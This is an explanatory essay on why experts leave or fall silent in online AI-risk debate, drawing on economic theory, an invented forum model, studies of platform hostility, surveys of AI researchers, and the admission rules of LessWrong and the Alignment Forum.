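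In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman explained why an organization suffers extra damage when it loses the members who care most about quality. Dissatisfied members can leave, which he called exit, or complain and press for improvement, which he called voice. Those who care most are often the best at complaining, but also the quickest to leave when they have a good alternative. If the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools, the public school loses its keenest critics. A forum could similarly lose the people best able to tell its moderators what is wrong. Loyalty slows the process, because loyal members stay longer and complain first.

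*Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) tested part of Hirschman's theory on tweets to major US airlines. The number of tweets rose when punctuality worsened, especially where the airline operated a large share of the local flights and customers had fewer alternatives. Airlines were also more likely to answer customers in those markets. Researchers with a lively private group chat already have an alternative to a public forum, so moderators may hear little from them before they leave. This extrapolates a long way from air passengers, and forum users have more options than Hirschman's choice between complaining and leaving. A researcher can read without posting, or can do as Turner did and criticise a site, announce his departure and later post there again.

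### When readers can't tell good arguments from bad

*The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), by the economist George Akerlof, describes a market in which bad products drive out good ones. Buyers can't tell a good used car from a bad one (a "lemon"), so they will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then keep them. This lowers the average value of the cars for sale, so buyers offer even less.

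In his extreme numerical example, car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and owners value each car at its quality. At a price *p* within that range, owners offer only cars worth *p* or less, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. Buyers value each car at 1.5 times its quality, which means they would pay at most three-quarters of *p*. Nobody buys at any price, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

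In a debate, writers are rewarded with attention instead of money. If general readers can't judge a technical argument, they may give a careful analysis no more attention than a confident bluff. The careful writer then gets too little attention to justify the work and stops. Akerlof also pointed out that the harm dishonest traders do includes the honest business that never takes place. Likewise, the harm from bluffing in a debate includes the posts that experts decide not to write, which are missing from a forum's archive.

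But Akerlof's sellers withdraw because buyers can't see quality, whereas experts may leave a forum because they also read it and weak arguments bore them. Readers also have more information than someone buying a car, since they can follow an author for years or see how other experts reply. Akerlof's remedies include guarantees, brand names and licences, and a writer's reputation works much like a brand name. The problem of hidden quality should therefore be worst for unknown writers, and on platforms where posts circulate without information about their authors. The Alignment Forum's membership badge is a kind of licence, with the side effects on status that one researcher disliked.

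### Staying but saying less

Even if everyone stays in a forum, people on one side of an argument could stop speaking up. In the 1970s the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that people fear isolation, so they track which opinions seem to be gaining ground and speak up less when they think their own view is losing. The view then looks weaker than it is, and more of the people who hold it go quiet. She called this the spiral of silence. Turner's worry that he would lose goodwill with LessWrong's moderators is close to the fear she described.

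Her theory was about public opinion in a whole society, where people can't easily find a different public. A researcher whose view is unpopular on LessWrong may be in the majority at work, as Shah more or less was in Berkeley. The theory also gives no reason to expect skilled people to go quiet before unskilled ones. The silence it describes doesn't depend on insults, so the minority on a forum could still keep its opinions to itself after an organiser had removed every rude comment.

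### An invented forum

Schelling (1978) retold Akerlof's story in *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*, a book about how individual choices add up to results that nobody chose. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, he treated it as a case of critical mass, in which each person's choice depends on how many others make the same one. Another of his cases is a seminar, which the lecture slides *Incentives and Collective Behavior* use to show how attendance can depend on the turnout people expect, and how a group can end up with an outcome nobody wants. If expectations matter this much, a widely read farewell post could do more damage than the author's departure itself.

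In an invented example, a forum has 20 experts, 30 informed amateurs and 50 combative users. For experts and amateurs, the benefit of staying is 10 times the share of users who aren't combative. That share is one half, so the benefit is 5. The burden of taking part is 4.5 for an expert and 3 for an amateur, and people leave when their burden exceeds the benefit. So far everyone stays.

Suppose that hostility adds 1 to both costs. The experts' cost rises to 5.5, above the benefit of 5, so they leave. Of the 80 users who remain, 30 aren't combative, so the benefit falls to 3.75. That is below the amateurs' cost, now 4, so they leave too.

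The amateurs left because of the combination of hostility and the loss of the experts. Hostility alone would not have driven them out, because 4 is less than 5, and neither would the loss of the experts in a polite forum, because 3 is less than 3.75. If an organiser interviewed the amateurs, they might say that the forum had become dull since the experts left, and the organiser might wrongly conclude that hostility had nothing to do with it.

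| Repair, made before anyone leaves | Benefit | Experts' cost | Amateurs' cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, then 3.75 | 5.5 | 4 | Experts leave, then amateurs |
| Remove 10 combative users | 5.56 | 5.5 | 4 | Both groups stay |
| Halve the hostility | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | Amateurs stay, experts are indifferent |
| Compensate each expert by 0.6 | 5 | 4.9 | 4 | Both groups stay |

Removing ten combative users is only just enough to keep the experts. Removing nine would raise the benefit to 5.49, and the experts would still leave. Even after ten removals, if two experts took new jobs and stopped posting, the benefit would fall to 5.45 and the other 18 would leave too. The amateurs would then stay, because 30 of the remaining 70 users wouldn't be combative and the benefit would be 4.29.

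Halving the hostility leaves the experts indifferent between staying and leaving, so any further annoyance would make them leave. It helps the amateurs more, because they would stay even without the experts. Compensation, which could be money, professional credit or help with dull work, has to exceed 0.5 to keep the experts. The amateurs then stay too, because the experts are still there, but compensation doesn't reduce the hostility and works only while it continues.

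All three repairs are much harder to make late. Suppose the organiser abolishes hostility after both groups have gone. An expert who came back alone would give up 4.5 to gain about 0.2. Even if all 30 amateurs had already returned, at least 11 experts would have to come back together for each to gain more than they gave up. In *Social Reinforcement*, Heal and Kunreuther study how a few people can tip a whole group from a bad state to a better one by acting together. An organiser trying to revive a forum might therefore do better to invite a group of colleagues than to approach them one at a time.

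### What the result depends on

The experts leave first only because the example gives them the higher cost. They leave all at once because they all have the same cost. If ten of them had a cost of 4.4, including hostility, the other ten would leave, the benefit would fall to 4.44, and everyone else would stay. Real people's costs differ, so a real forum might lose some of its experts without collapsing.

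The assumption that the benefit depends on the share of worthwhile users matters most for the first repair. If people cared only about the number of worthwhile users, removing combative ones would help only by reducing hostility. Schelling noted that when proportions matter, dividing a population can change how people behave. If the 50 experts and amateurs had their own room, the benefit there would be 10. Zhang cited Facebook as a site that grew enormously with only a moderate loss of quality, because users saw only their own part of it.

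The example also leaves out newcomers, loyalty and the extra correcting left to the experts who remain. In it, combative users are a fixed type whom an organiser can recognise. Yudkowsky warned against ejecting dissenters quickly, because the group's position then shifts and someone else becomes the oddball. He thought even articulate trolls could be useful, since they make milder disagreement look reasonable, but added that this theory may not have served him well in practice.

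A similar rule for staying or leaving has some support from real data. Garcia, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2013), in *Social Resilience in Online Communities*, applied such a rule to Friendster, a large social network that failed, and to four other networks. In their model, users stay as long as the benefit they get from their friends outweighs the effort of taking part. They illustrate it with a small network whose members leave if they have fewer than three friends. The first departures leave nine people, some of whom now have too few friends, and eventually only four remain. Even a user with many friends may leave if those friends have few friends of their own.

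The researchers calculated that the same rise in drawbacks relative to benefits would shrink some of the networks much more than others. They deliberately didn't address why people start leaving, so their work isn't evidence that hostility is the cause. They also cite a study of another network in which 65 per cent of users with no friends on the site were still active after three months, so friends don't always matter. People who visit a forum mainly to read may not care much who else has left.

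### Prolific writers as a rival explanation

LessWrong's history suggests that a forum can lose people for reasons that have little to do with manners. Few people can write well and often, and communities gather around those who do. On this account, LessWrong declined for a time because Yudkowsky stopped being active there and Alexander moved to his own blog, Slate Star Codex, and readers followed him. Alexander moved partly to write about politics, which LessWrong had traditionally avoided, so this part of his reason was the forum's limits on topics rather than rudeness. Gwern's preference for building up his own website also fits this account.

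The presence of prolific writers explains where readers gather better than it explains how well those readers argue. One LessWrong user accepted that readers follow prolific writers, but thought the comments on Slate Star Codex were fairly poor compared with those of LessWrong's best years. They wondered whether politics had attracted less careful readers, or whether weak comments survived because nobody could downvote them. Another user suspected that people remember the best of early LessWrong and forget the poor material.

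Both explanations can be true of the same forum, since hostility may drive out a prolific writer whose readers then follow. To tell them apart, an organiser needs cases in which a leading writer stopped posting on a polite forum for an unrelated reason, such as illness or a new employer's rules. If skilled commenters then drift away, losing a leading writer matters even without hostility. If skilled commenters leave a hostile forum while its leading writer is still posting and its readership holds up, hostility is the more likely cause.

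The order in which people leave and where they go can also help show why they left. If readers are following a writer, they should leave after the writer does and start commenting wherever the writer now publishes. If hostility is driving people away, the busiest experts should leave early, perhaps before any famous participant, and many should move to private conversation. This second pattern is weaker evidence, because busy people also stop posting for reasons unrelated to the forum.

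A better test would be an experiment in which a forum moderated insults more strictly in randomly chosen threads, while the same writers posted in all of them. If hostility mattered, and not only who was writing, skilled commenters would be more likely to return to the stricter threads. The stricter moderation would have to change the threads a lot, though. In the invented forum, removing nine combative users doesn't keep a single expert, so an organiser who tried a mild change and saw no effect could easily conclude that hostility was harmless.

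## What studies show about hostility and withdrawal

Studies of Wikipedia, Reddit and other large sites offer mixed evidence on whether hostility drives people away. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. Quitting an encyclopedia, for example, is a greater withdrawal than leaving one comment thread. None of these studies covered AI experts, and two recent surveys of AI researchers didn't measure withdrawal.

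### Wikipedia editors after a toxic comment

Some of the best evidence that hostility drives contributors away from a project comes from Wikipedia. *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* (Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier, 2023) covers 57 million comments on the personal talk pages of 8.5 million editors, over 20 years in the six most active languages. Editors use these pages to write to each other directly, so a rude comment there has a clear target.

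The researchers identified toxic comments using Perspective, a Google program that scores text for rudeness and abuse. They counted a comment as toxic if it scored at least 0.8 out of 1 on any of six scales, meaning that about eight in ten raters would call it toxic.

They then counted the days on which each recipient edited Wikipedia in the 100 days before the comment and the 100 days after. A before-and-after comparison alone might have exaggerated the harm, because editors attract comments when they are busy and would later become less active anyway. The researchers therefore picked a second group of editors who had been equally active on average but had received an ordinary comment, and subtracted any change in that group from the change in the first.

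On English Wikipedia, the 36,332 editors who had received a toxic comment lost an average of 1.2 active days over the next 100 days. The loss ranged from 0.3 days on the Italian edition to 1.9 on the French, though the program used to identify toxic comments may judge some languages more severely than others. These small averages combine editors who carried on as before with others who never came back.

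Smirnov and colleagues also studied permanent departures. On English Wikipedia, 47 per cent of new editors stop after a single edit, while only 0.7 per cent of those who reach 100 edits stop there. In all six editions, at every stage from the first edit to the hundredth, editors were more likely to leave after a toxic comment. Newcomers who received one after their first or second edit were 1.8 times less likely to continue than other newcomers.

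A professor who posts on LessWrong for the first time also has no habit of visiting the site and perhaps no friends there. The invented forum in the previous section lost its experts first because their time was worth more. A real forum might also lose them because many of them are new to it. But the harm on Wikipedia extended beyond newcomers. The estimated loss was larger when the analysis covered only more active editors, and larger again for more severely toxic comments.

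The study can't prove that the comments caused the losses. The researchers acknowledge that a wider conflict could explain both the insult and the drop in activity. For example, an editor whose work others keep deleting might receive an insult and also lose heart over the deletions. But the researchers point out that editors report leaving over harassment. In a voluntary survey of 3,845 Wikipedia editors in 2015, 20 per cent of those who had witnessed harassment said they had stopped contributing for a while, and 5 per cent said they had stopped altogether. Errors by the scoring program probably don't explain the result, because in the researchers' simulations mislabelled comments generally made the estimated loss too small.

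Like forum users, Wikipedia editors are unpaid and can leave whenever they like. They are less like an AI researcher who argues in public under a professional reputation. The researcher has more to lose from an insult that colleagues can read, but may also have had more practice with harsh reviewers.

### People who never post

Most studies of online debate miss the people who read and say nothing, because they leave no comments to analyse. *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* (Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) avoided this problem by recruiting people before the discussion started. The researchers randomly assigned 520 Americans to six private Reddit communities. For four weeks in the summer of 2024, they gave each community the same 20 political issues to discuss and surveyed the members every week.

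Of the 520 participants, 331 wrote at least one comment. The study classed the others as lurkers if they had answered at least one weekly survey. Compared with people who posted, lurkers saw the discussions as more toxic and less enjoyable or constructive, and the other members as more polarised, less respectful and less knowledgeable. The complaints about knowledge and constructiveness are close to a complaint about the quality of argument, which toxicity scores hardly measure.

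Among the people who did post, the pattern was almost the reverse, and those who saw the discussion as toxic and the group as polarised and ignorant tended to post more. Oswald and colleagues suggest that people who are sensitive to toxicity tend never to start posting, which leaves the discussion to people who mind it less or may even enjoy it. If the same happens on an AI forum, its busiest members may complain about the tone for years without intending to leave, and their complaints would be a poor guide to what keeps other experts silent.

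How toxic members found the discussion correlated only weakly with Perspective's toxicity scores for their communities (0.15, where 1 would be perfect agreement). All six communities were fairly polite, so there was little variation for members to notice. Even so, an organiser can't assume from a forum's low toxicity scores that its members find it civil.

The link between people's impressions of a group and their silence doesn't show which came first. Someone who feels out of place may say nothing and also judge the group harshly. Some participants gave reasons for staying silent that were unrelated to rudeness. Several said they had nothing to add, and some felt intimidated by how sophisticated the discussion was. A forum full of excellent technical argument could discourage people in the same way.

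The researchers also tested two remedies, each in two of the six communities. In two communities, members could earn $2 for each day they wrote at least one serious comment, up to $40. In two others, the researchers reminded members to stay civil and on topic and to avoid harassment, and turned on Reddit's automatic filters. The last two communities had neither remedy.

Payment spread the comments more evenly among members, and the paid comments were no shorter than the others. The researchers considered the effect limited for such a strong incentive, since most of the gap between silent and active members remained. For an AI researcher, $2 a day wouldn't be a strong incentive. The result makes it more plausible that payment can bring quiet people into a discussion, but it doesn't show how much an expert would need to be paid.

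The reminders made no detectable difference to who took part or to how toxic the comments were. The average toxicity score across the study was only 0.11 out of 1, so there was little toxicity to reduce. With only two communities per remedy, the study could also easily have missed a moderate effect. Reminding polite people to be polite probably achieves little, but the researchers didn't punish or remove rude comments, so the experiment doesn't show whether enforcing a rule on a hostile forum would help.

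Members also tended to comment more on later days if their earlier comments had received more upvotes than downvotes. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis and didn't assign votes at random, so better writers may simply have earned more upvotes and had more to say. Still, the pattern fits the complaints about karma from LessWrong and EA Forum users.

### Conversations that continue despite toxicity

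The strongest evidence against the idea that hostility makes people leave a discussion comes from *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* (Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues, 2024). The researchers analysed about 500 million comments posted over 34 years on eight platforms, including Facebook, Reddit, Twitter and Usenet. They identified toxic comments with Perspective, a tool whose makers define a toxic comment partly as one likely to make people leave a discussion, and tested whether people do leave.

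Researchers divided long threads into equal stretches. For each stretch, they calculated the share of comments that were toxic and the ratio of different commenters to comments. If 80 people write 100 comments, for example, the ratio is 0.8. As threads went on, this ratio fell because fewer people were writing more of the comments, while toxicity stayed roughly level. The ratio also fell in much the same way in toxic threads as in the others. If toxicity were driving people out, it should have fallen more steeply in the toxic threads.

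Longer threads contained a larger share of toxic comments. Avalle and colleagues suspect that disagreement explains part of this, because threads whose participants had more varied political views were both longer and more toxic. Toxicity also tended to peak when comments arrived fastest. An organiser who looked only at activity might therefore conclude that a hostile thread was a success.

The correlation between toxicity and participation differed widely between sets of threads, with no consistent pattern. *Toxic behaviour facilitates echo chamber formation*, a modelling paper, describes the same results as showing large negative relationships between toxicity and user activity on Twitter. The overall finding is that toxicity doesn't reliably drive people out of threads, but it may do so in some places.

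The finding also doesn't contradict the Wikipedia study. Someone who is insulted may stay to finish the argument and then never return to the site. Smirnov and colleagues would count that person as a lost contributor, even though Avalle and colleagues would record an active thread. The measure of participation also doesn't account for who is commenting. If ten enthusiasts replaced ten experts in a thread and wrote just as many comments, the figure would stay the same.

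Avalle and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no data on passive users, so toxicity could still discourage people from joining a conversation even if it doesn't make them leave one. The findings on Reddit lurkers suggest that this does happen. For a forum on AI risk, the experts who read a hostile thread and decide not to post may be a bigger loss than the few who leave it.

### Whether the setting makes people hostile

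To reduce hostility, an organiser has to know whether the online setting produces it or only exposes it. In *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility*, Bor and Petersen (2022) tested the popular theory that people behave worse online because human psychology is suited to face-to-face conversation. They distinguished three ways this could happen: online settings might change how people behave, attract people who are more hostile, or make discussions seem worse than they are.

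Their eight studies give little support to the idea that impersonal technology makes people hostile. According to a summary by PoliSciData, a political science site, the findings point to hostile people who are driven by status, and whose behaviour is more visible online than offline. Every visitor to a forum can read an insult that only the people at the table would hear over dinner. If this is right, an organiser who moves the same people from a forum to a conference shouldn't expect them to become kinder, although fewer people will witness what they say.

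Other evidence suggests that the setting still matters for most people. Alvisi, Popa and colleagues (2026), in *From toxicity to conformity*, studied more than 500 million messages on Telegram and found that most users adjust how polite they are to match the chat they are in. Both findings could be true if a few people are hostile everywhere and most people follow the local custom. In that case, the hostile minority would do extra damage because others copy it.

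Neither study concerned AI experts, and political hostility may have different causes from hostility in a technical dispute. A machine learning researcher who sneers at a forecast may also be seeking status, but perhaps among people who approve of that behavior.

### Which scientists face most hostility

Scientists in some other fields have faced public attacks for longer than AI researchers have. In *Scholars Under Attack*, an editorial introducing nine commentaries from 2026, Fähnrich, Almeida and colleagues list climate science, gender studies, animal research, genetic engineering and social media research among the targets. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers and health officials in several countries reported threats to their safety that made their work harder.

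Exposure to hostility varies even within a field. According to Fähnrich and colleagues, it depends heavily on gender, nationality, ethnicity, seniority and institutional position, as well as on the subject. They describe a survey of academics in six European countries in which public engagement was a risk factor for online harassment. Another of the commentaries, about Spain, found that women who appeared in the media faced sexist remarks and attacks on their competence. Smirnov and colleagues cite research in which men and women were equally likely to face online harassment, but women experienced more severe kinds and were more likely to censor themselves to avoid it.

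Bor, Marie and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,202 people in 30 countries for *Social media users experience more political hostility*. Social media users reported more political hostility in countries that were less democratic and more economically unequal. The respondents were members of the public, but a conference that invites speakers from many countries should still expect the same public appearance to be riskier for some speakers than for others.

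An organiser who averages all speakers' reports of how they were treated could easily miss abuse concentrated in one group. Suppose that 18 senior men report no trouble and two junior women each receive a stream of abuse. Only 10 per cent of the speakers were abused, which sounds tolerable, but that includes every junior woman who spoke. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but the organiser would still have good reason to ask each woman what happened.

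Some researchers put up with hostility, and a few gain from it. One of the commentaries draws on interviews with social scientists who post on TikTok. Negative comments made their videos more visible and reassured them that they were reaching people. Scientists who don't adapt in this way may stop posting, so interviews with those who still post probably understate the harm hostility does.

Fähnrich and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. Researchers define hostility differently, rely heavily on case studies and have little data that follow the same scientists over time, so it is hardly possible to say whether attacks are increasing. A survey of scientists who have spoken publicly, such as *Nature*'s 2021 survey on Covid-19, can record how speaking out harmed them. But it leaves out scientists who saw what happened to a colleague and then declined every interview.

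### What the surveys of AI researchers measured

The largest recent survey of AI researchers sampled people much closer to those an AI forum wants. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 AI paper authors in June 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Their reported response rate of 7.6 per cent matches the number of people who started the survey, but the responses they analysed came from 4.3 per cent of those invited. The survey team assumes that people interested in such questions were more likely to answer.

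In one survey, 3,718 people wrote down the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Karanam notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an account of the same survey, that a further 4 per cent named alignment and control.

The 3 per cent figure is easy to misuse in a debate because the question allowed only one main worry. Someone can think extinction is possible and still worry more about fraud or unemployment. The result is therefore compatible with the AI Impacts survey, which asked how likely such a catastrophe was. It does suggest that few AI researchers would choose to discuss extinction. If most of them stay away from a forum about it, the reason may simply be that other subjects concern them more.

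Hype was the main concern for 5.1 per cent of respondents, and public misunderstanding of the technology for 5.4 per cent. Each group was larger than the one that named existential risk. Among respondents who didn't think artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 10 per cent named hype, compared with 2 per cent of those who did. These sceptics may have the strongest complaint about the quality of public debate, and an organiser who wants opposing views would particularly like to invite them. O'Donovan and colleagues didn't report whether such worries make researchers speak up or keep quiet.

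One aim of the survey was to learn how researchers imagine public engagement, but the paper has little on it. Researchers in universities, companies and the public sector were about equally likely to think that most people don't understand AI's risks, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. The authors argue that a few powerful voices dominate the debate and risk sidelining researchers, and they call for new forms of public dialogue. They don't report how many respondents had spoken publicly, met hostility or stopped taking part, so the survey doesn't measure withdrawal.

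Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those he emailed. Two-thirds were academics, and most of the small group of safety researchers came through a fellowship in which Field took part. The experts' beliefs fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. Of all the experts, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If these experts are at all typical, indifference doesn't explain why so few of their colleagues speak about the subject.

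Field's results offer some support for Krueger's view that researchers often don't know the arguments. Field asked experts about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation. About 63 per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (-0.23). People who already worry about AI may also read more about it, so unfamiliarity may not cause the scepticism.

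He also had each expert read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article for comparison. Opinions changed little, and he found no significant effect from any of the texts. Organisers can reasonably hope that introducing newcomers to the arguments will help them take part, but this result gives little reason to expect it to change their minds.

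Field remarks that the online debate has begun to turn tribal, with labels such as "doomer" and "accelerationist", but he didn't measure this and reports no figures on hostility or withdrawal from public discussion. The closest evidence in his data is that 24 of the 111 participants dropped out before the last third of the survey. They may have run out of time, or disliked the questions, as Dietterich disliked those of AI Impacts.

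The researchers who measured participation studied other groups, and those who questioned AI experts measured opinions.

| Study | People | Measure of taking part | Distance from AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smirnov and colleagues | Editors on six Wikipedias | Active days, and whether they ever edited again | Volunteers writing an encyclopedia |
| Oswald and colleagues | 520 American Reddit users | Whether and how often they commented in four weeks | Mostly liberal members of the public, discussing politics |
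| Avalle and colleagues | Commenters on eight platforms | Different people per comment as a thread goes on | No separate figures for experts |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 AI researchers | None | The right population, but from the small share who answered |
| Field | 111 AI experts | None | The right population, but a very small sample |

### Measuring retention without counting only survivors

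An organiser can learn more about a particular forum by measuring it directly, but a survey of current users is misleading because it misses the people who have already left. This error, called survivorship bias, probably affects the 2015 Wikipedia survey, because editors who had quit for good were unlikely to see the invitation. The figure of 5 per cent who said they had stopped altogether may therefore be far too low.

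In a hypothetical case, 100 experts join a forum and 40 leave within a year, 24 of them because of hostility. Of the 60 who stay, 6 complain of hostility, so a survey of current users gives a rate of 10 per cent. But the survey leaves out the 24 whom hostility drove away. Hostility has driven out or troubled 30 of the original 100, so the true rate is 30 per cent.

New arrivals make the error worse. If 40 more experts join and have no complaints yet, the survey finds 6 complaints among 100 people. The organiser sees a low complaint rate and a steady number of experts, even though hostility has driven out 24 experts in a year.

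To avoid this, the organiser should list the experts at the start and follow everyone on the list. Retention is the share of the list still contributing after a stated period, which here is 60 per cent after a year. The list should include people who joined and never posted. Oswald and colleagues could study lurkers only because they had such a list, although they excluded from that analysis anyone who joined and then did nothing. An organiser should keep those people in, since some of them may have left after a brief look at the discussion.

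The organiser also has to decide in advance what counts as contributing. If one post a year is enough, Turner counts as retained on LessWrong, even though he announced his departure. A stricter rule could require at least half of someone's earlier activity, so that people who have cut back sharply also count as having left. The measurement period should be long enough that a stressful month doesn't count as a departure.

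The organiser has a list of who left but still has to ask them why, and many won't answer. Suppose 20 of the 40 who left reply, and 15 of them blame hostility. Adding the 6 complaints from people who stayed gives 21 known cases among the original 100. The true figure is then between 21 per cent, if none of the 20 who didn't reply left because of hostility, and 41 per cent, if all of them did. The organiser should report that whole range. Assuming that the people who didn't reply resemble those who did would give 36 per cent, which is too high in this case because angry people were more willing to answer.

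Even perfect answers wouldn't show how many experts a friendlier forum would have kept, because some of the 24 would have left later in the year anyway, for a new job or a better place to write. Of the other 76 experts, 16 (about 21 per cent) left for such reasons. If the same share of the 24 would have gone, a forum without hostility would have lost about 5 of them and kept 19, for a retention rate of about 79 per cent instead of 60. An organiser can therefore account for Pace's point about how many writers stop anyway.

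Another approach is to compare people who received insults with similar people who didn't, as Smirnov and colleagues did. A single forum is usually too small for this. Suppose that 40 of the 100 experts had received insults, and that 20 of those 40 left, along with 20 of the other 60. Even if insults made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as wide as this one, 50 per cent against 33 per cent, about one time in ten. The comparison also misses experts who left because of how others were treated. There must be at least four of them here, because 24 experts left because of hostility and only 20 of those who left had received insults. Several forums could pool their figures to reduce the problem of chance, provided that they all defined insults and departures in the same way.

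News events can make it hard for an organiser to tell whether new rules improve retention. Hebbelstrup Rye Rasmussen and Petersen (2023), in *The event-driven nature of online political hostility*, found that offline political events were behind all the major shifts in hostility on Twitter during the 2020 American election year. A forum that introduced stricter moderation in August 2026 would have faced the uproar over Coxon's resignation a few weeks later, and might have lost experts that autumn even if the new rules were working. Losses over the same period at a similar forum that kept its old rules would give the organiser some idea of how many people the news alone had driven away.

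## Deciding who may take part

Organisers can change who enters a discussion as well as how people behave in it. They can let anyone post, check newcomers' first posts, let only approved members post directly, or hold a closed meeting. Each successive option generally saves experts some time on weak arguments, but makes it harder for everyone else to join in or check what the experts said. The evidence comes from the AI debate itself, and nearly all of it is testimony from organisers, participants and people who failed to get in. None of them reports whether a rule kept experts in the discussion for longer.

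### Open posting and checks on first posts

Open posting takes the least effort for an expert to join. A professor who spots an error can correct it in five minutes without applying to anyone, even if no organiser would have thought to invite them. It works less well when people post more than anyone can read. After a run of poor posts, one LessWrong reader began skimming more and reading less by new authors. An expert who is new to a site gains little from being able to post if regular readers skip unfamiliar names.

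LessWrong had this problem in 2023, when interest in AI brought in many new users. The site tightened its rules for them, requiring a moderator to approve a newcomer's first post. In response to the influx, the lead moderator also wrote a guide for new users, which LessWrong sends to everyone who joins. The draft *New User's Guide to LessWrong* introduced the site as a community for improving human reasoning and decision-making, so people who came only to discuss AI learned that the site had a broader purpose.

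One supporter of high standards compared LessWrong to a university, which is hard to enter but produces ideas that eventually reach the public. Another user thought it odd to expect someone writing about the inner workings of neural networks to have read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning. A moderator replied that he didn't mind where people had learned the skills, but that such work benefits from probability theory, the philosophy of science, and some skills that aren't standard in machine learning. Such a check selects for outlook as well as competence, so it could turn away the researchers whose absence Shah regretted.

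A rejected newcomer has described submitting a post that proposed a way to measure AI alignment. By the newcomer's account, moderators first found it too simple, then too complex once it had more detail. One moderator eventually said he hadn't read it closely enough to judge it and didn't expect to approve any version of it as a first post. The newcomer saw no point in writing something else just to unlock the account, posted in an open thread instead, and was banned.

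The writer blamed gatekeeping, but that account is one-sided. When the writer complained on another forum, a reader replied that the ideas in the post were scattered and hard to follow. The writer thanked the reader and said that such feedback would have made the post simpler. The moderators were probably right about the post, but they might have prevented much of the quarrel if they had explained the problem in one plain sentence.

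A first-post check achieves more when a forum receives many poor posts. Suppose that 200 newcomers post in a month and 10 of them have something useful to add. Without a check, 5 per cent of the new posts are worth reading. If moderators approve 8 of the 10 good posts and 10 of the 190 others, the share rises to 44 per cent, and readers have a reason to look at new authors again. But the forum also loses two good contributors, and neither its readers nor its moderators will know who they were. If only 20 newcomers had posted, 10 of them usefully, the same error rates would still exclude two good contributors. The share worth reading would rise only from 50 to about 94 per cent, and readers could have sorted through 20 posts themselves.

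### How the Alignment Forum selects its members

The team behind LessWrong launched the Alignment Forum in 2018 to serve both newcomers and researchers. Raymond Arnold explained in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* that accessible discussion had helped newcomers catch up and get involved, but that a "semi-private forum" would better meet some needs of researchers. The forum therefore restricts who can contribute but lets anyone read everything.

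The AI Alignment Forum had between 50 and 100 members in 2021, according to its FAQ. Members can post directly and promote other people's writing. If a non-member leaves a good comment on LessWrong, a member or administrator can promote it so that it also appears on the Alignment Forum. The writer can join the discussion there, but only about the promoted piece.

Doing alignment work professionally, even very well, isn't enough to become a member. The team usually waits until several existing members are excited about a person's work. It sets the bar this high partly because each new member can promote content and so helps decide what the others read.

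The most direct evidence that an admission rule can attract AI experts comes from an administrator's reply to *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*. He recalled that almost every researcher the team consulted had refused to take part in an open online forum, because the quality of nearly all such forums was so low. For these researchers, he wrote, the closed membership was "almost the full value-add", because they could rely on finding good posts and comments, and could send colleagues a link without worrying about what else was on the page. This account is, however, an organiser's memory of what people said they would do.

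He was answering a complaint from a researcher who had co-written a review of work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems. The review appeared on the forum in April 2021, but the researcher couldn't reply to comments because only members could. The researcher had applied for membership three times and had reached the team only through an acquaintance. The administrator apologised and called the problem with co-authors a bug. He also explained that the team didn't answer applications. It kept them as information for its next round of invitations and invited only people it trusted who had a long record of good work.

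The researcher replied that this was clearer and stricter than anything on the application form, and asked whether their own record was good enough. The administrator said the team had considered it and decided it wasn't, at least for now. But he admitted that the moderators might have a blind spot about interpretability, and that he might later feel silly about the decision. Moderators can't reliably recognise good work in a branch of the field they don't follow, so a group that approves its members may keep missing the people who would broaden it.

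In *How does one get invited to the alignment forum*, even a new member asked why the forum had accepted them. A moderator replied that he had gone through a batch of old applications and approved three or four. He said people usually got in by writing LessWrong comments that members promoted, by being someone whose name he recognised for good alignment work, or by attending an event whose guests the team thought should be members. The last two routes favour people who already know the right people, and the rejected researcher had warned the team against looking like an old boys' club.

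The researcher objected most to having to post on LessWrong and hope that a member noticed. The researcher predicted that academics would react badly to learning that they could reach a leading safety forum only by posting on a site about rationality, and had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference. The administrator thought this was the wrong comparison. He saw membership as more like a seat on a conference committee, and thought submitting a single post was no harder than submitting to a journal.

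He also said the team had avoided trial memberships because they take a lot of moderators' time and people who fail the trial feel that they have lost something. It had avoided queues because they leave authors waiting for days without a reply, and explaining every decision would have needed two or three full-time staff. The easier route that the forum opened to outsiders in August 2021 still involves a queue. According to a notice for non-members on the AI Alignment Forum, though, the team decides on each submission within three days and gives at least one sentence of explanation if it refuses. LessWrong publishes the piece in the meantime, so its author can get replies straight away. This largely deals with the complaint about waiting and hoping, but it doesn't make the standard for membership any clearer.

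The forum's link with LessWrong has drawbacks for experts. Some don't want their work to appear beside essays on rationality, and one user complained that members had promoted an odd selection of that user's comments, which misled visitors about the user's views. The administrator accepted that the link could harm the forum's reputation, but defended it because earlier alignment forums had usually failed to attract enough people, and many of the researchers he wanted were already checking LessWrong.

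### Puerto Rico, 2015

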